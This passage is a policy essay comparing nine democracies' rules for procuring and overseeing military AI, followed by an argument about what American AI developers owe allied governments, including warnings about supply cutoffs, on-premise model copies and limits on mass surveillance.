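India has few binding rules on military AI. Its armed forces adopted a framework in 2024 for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy. In 2023, India was one of four countries to vote against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. It has no law written to compel AI developers, though in past wars its parliament quickly passed acts granting sweeping powers over the economy.

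### Nine democracies compared

| | Who supplies | Main rules | Can the state compel supply? | Who limits use | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own leading developers | Pentagon directive, NSPM-11 | Existing products, probably; retraining is unclear | The Pentagon, and suppliers' remaining terms | Inspectors general, Congress, courts |
| Britain | Palantir, with American models; British firms | JSP 936 | In an emergency, for 30 days at a time | Defence ministry | Mostly ministry officials; Parliament |
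| France | Mistral and the state agency AMIAD | Ministry policy | Yes, even if a threat is only foreseeable | Defence ministry | Parliament, weakly |
| Germany | Helsing and others; Google's cloud | Constitutional rulings, procurement law | Mainly if the Bundestag agrees | Government and courts | The Bundestag |
| Israel | The army itself; Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Israeli law, the Nimbus contract | Firms in Israel, under emergency laws | The army; Microsoft for its own services | Parliament and courts, often in secret |
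| Ukraine | Ukrainian firms, Palantir, SpaceX | Martial law, data-access rules | Firms in Ukraine, very broadly | Defence ministry and commanders | Parliament, but no wartime elections |
| Japan | Mostly domestic arms makers | 2025 guidelines, for research and development | Only under attack, and not clearly for software | Defence ministry | Ministry reviewers, parliament |
| South Korea | Mostly domestic firms | Defence excluded from the AI Basic Act | In wartime, under requisition law | Defence ministry | New assistant minister, parliament |
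| India | State laboratories and domestic firms | 2024 evaluation framework | No law written for it | Armed forces | Parliament, state auditor |

The effect of contract law is clearest in Israel, where Microsoft and Amazon served the same military in the same war. Microsoft could cut off a unit because its standard terms applied, while Amazon had reportedly promised never to do so. Law also lets Japan cancel a project on policy grounds and lets German members of parliament see large contracts before they are signed. The EU and South Korea both exclude defence from their AI laws, so in most of these countries the ministry that wants a system also writes the rules for it.

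The threat a country faces explains how much risk it will accept, but doesn't determine all of its policy on military AI. Ukraine shares combat footage and automates interception because Russia attacks it every day. Israel wanted a supplier that could not withdraw during a war. South Korea has lived with North Korea's threats for decades, yet members of parliament from both main parties are asking for a law on military AI.

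Lacking a leading developer at home mostly changes what a government fears. The Pentagon worried that an American company's moral objections would obstruct it, while India, Japan and the European states also have to worry that the US government will cut off their supply. Israel responded by having Google and Amazon build data centres on its soil under strict terms, and Ukraine responded by offering something the Americans lacked.

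### What does an American developer owe to allied democracies?

Unlike the argument that developers owe a debt to the American state, Amodei's argument gives them a reason to help Japan or Ukraine, because his strategy depends on a coalition of democracies. Allies can hardly rely on a model for their defence if they could suddenly lose access to it, so a developer that believes in that coalition should make its service as dependable as American law allows.

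A developer can't promise to defy an export order, but before signing it can tell an ally's defence ministry that the US government may cut off the service. It can also help the ministry prepare a substitute and apply in advance for permission to keep a copy of the model running on the ally's own servers. Such a copy would be easier to steal and harder for the developer to monitor, so it makes most sense for an ally with good security and independent inspectors.

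The duty to warn applies to allies with little change. A model that can break into American hospitals' computers can break into Korean ones too, and warning their defenders takes the developer little effort. If US rules limit what the developer can share, it should ask the US government to pass the warning on.

Developers' duty to supply allies is as narrow as their duty to supply their own government, though Ukraine's need for Starlink in 2022 came close to creating such a duty. Developers that train on Ukrainian combat data owe Ukraine more, because they chose to accept the benefit. If Ukraine's footage improves a company's drone software, the company should at least let Ukraine use the improved version on fair terms.

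A use can be unacceptable even when the customer is an ally. A UN commission of inquiry has called Israel's campaign in Gaza genocide, which Israel denies. A supplier can't resolve that dispute, but it can examine more closely how its products are used there. The UN's principles for business call for heightened checks of this kind in conflict zones, and IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* judges technology companies by whether they carry them out. Microsoft's response is therefore a better model than Nimbus. The company suspended particular services, let the customer respond, and continued its work against cyberattacks.

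Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance protects civilians in every country, unlike the American developers' limits in the Pentagon dispute. An American developer that sells to the Japanese or German government should forbid that government to use the model for mass surveillance of its own citizens or any other country's.

A developer should not promise an ally secret help against American courts, as the Nimbus signal reportedly requires. It can say openly that a court may demand the ally's data, challenge orders that go too far, and let the ally hold the encryption keys for stored files, so the company has no readable copies to hand over.
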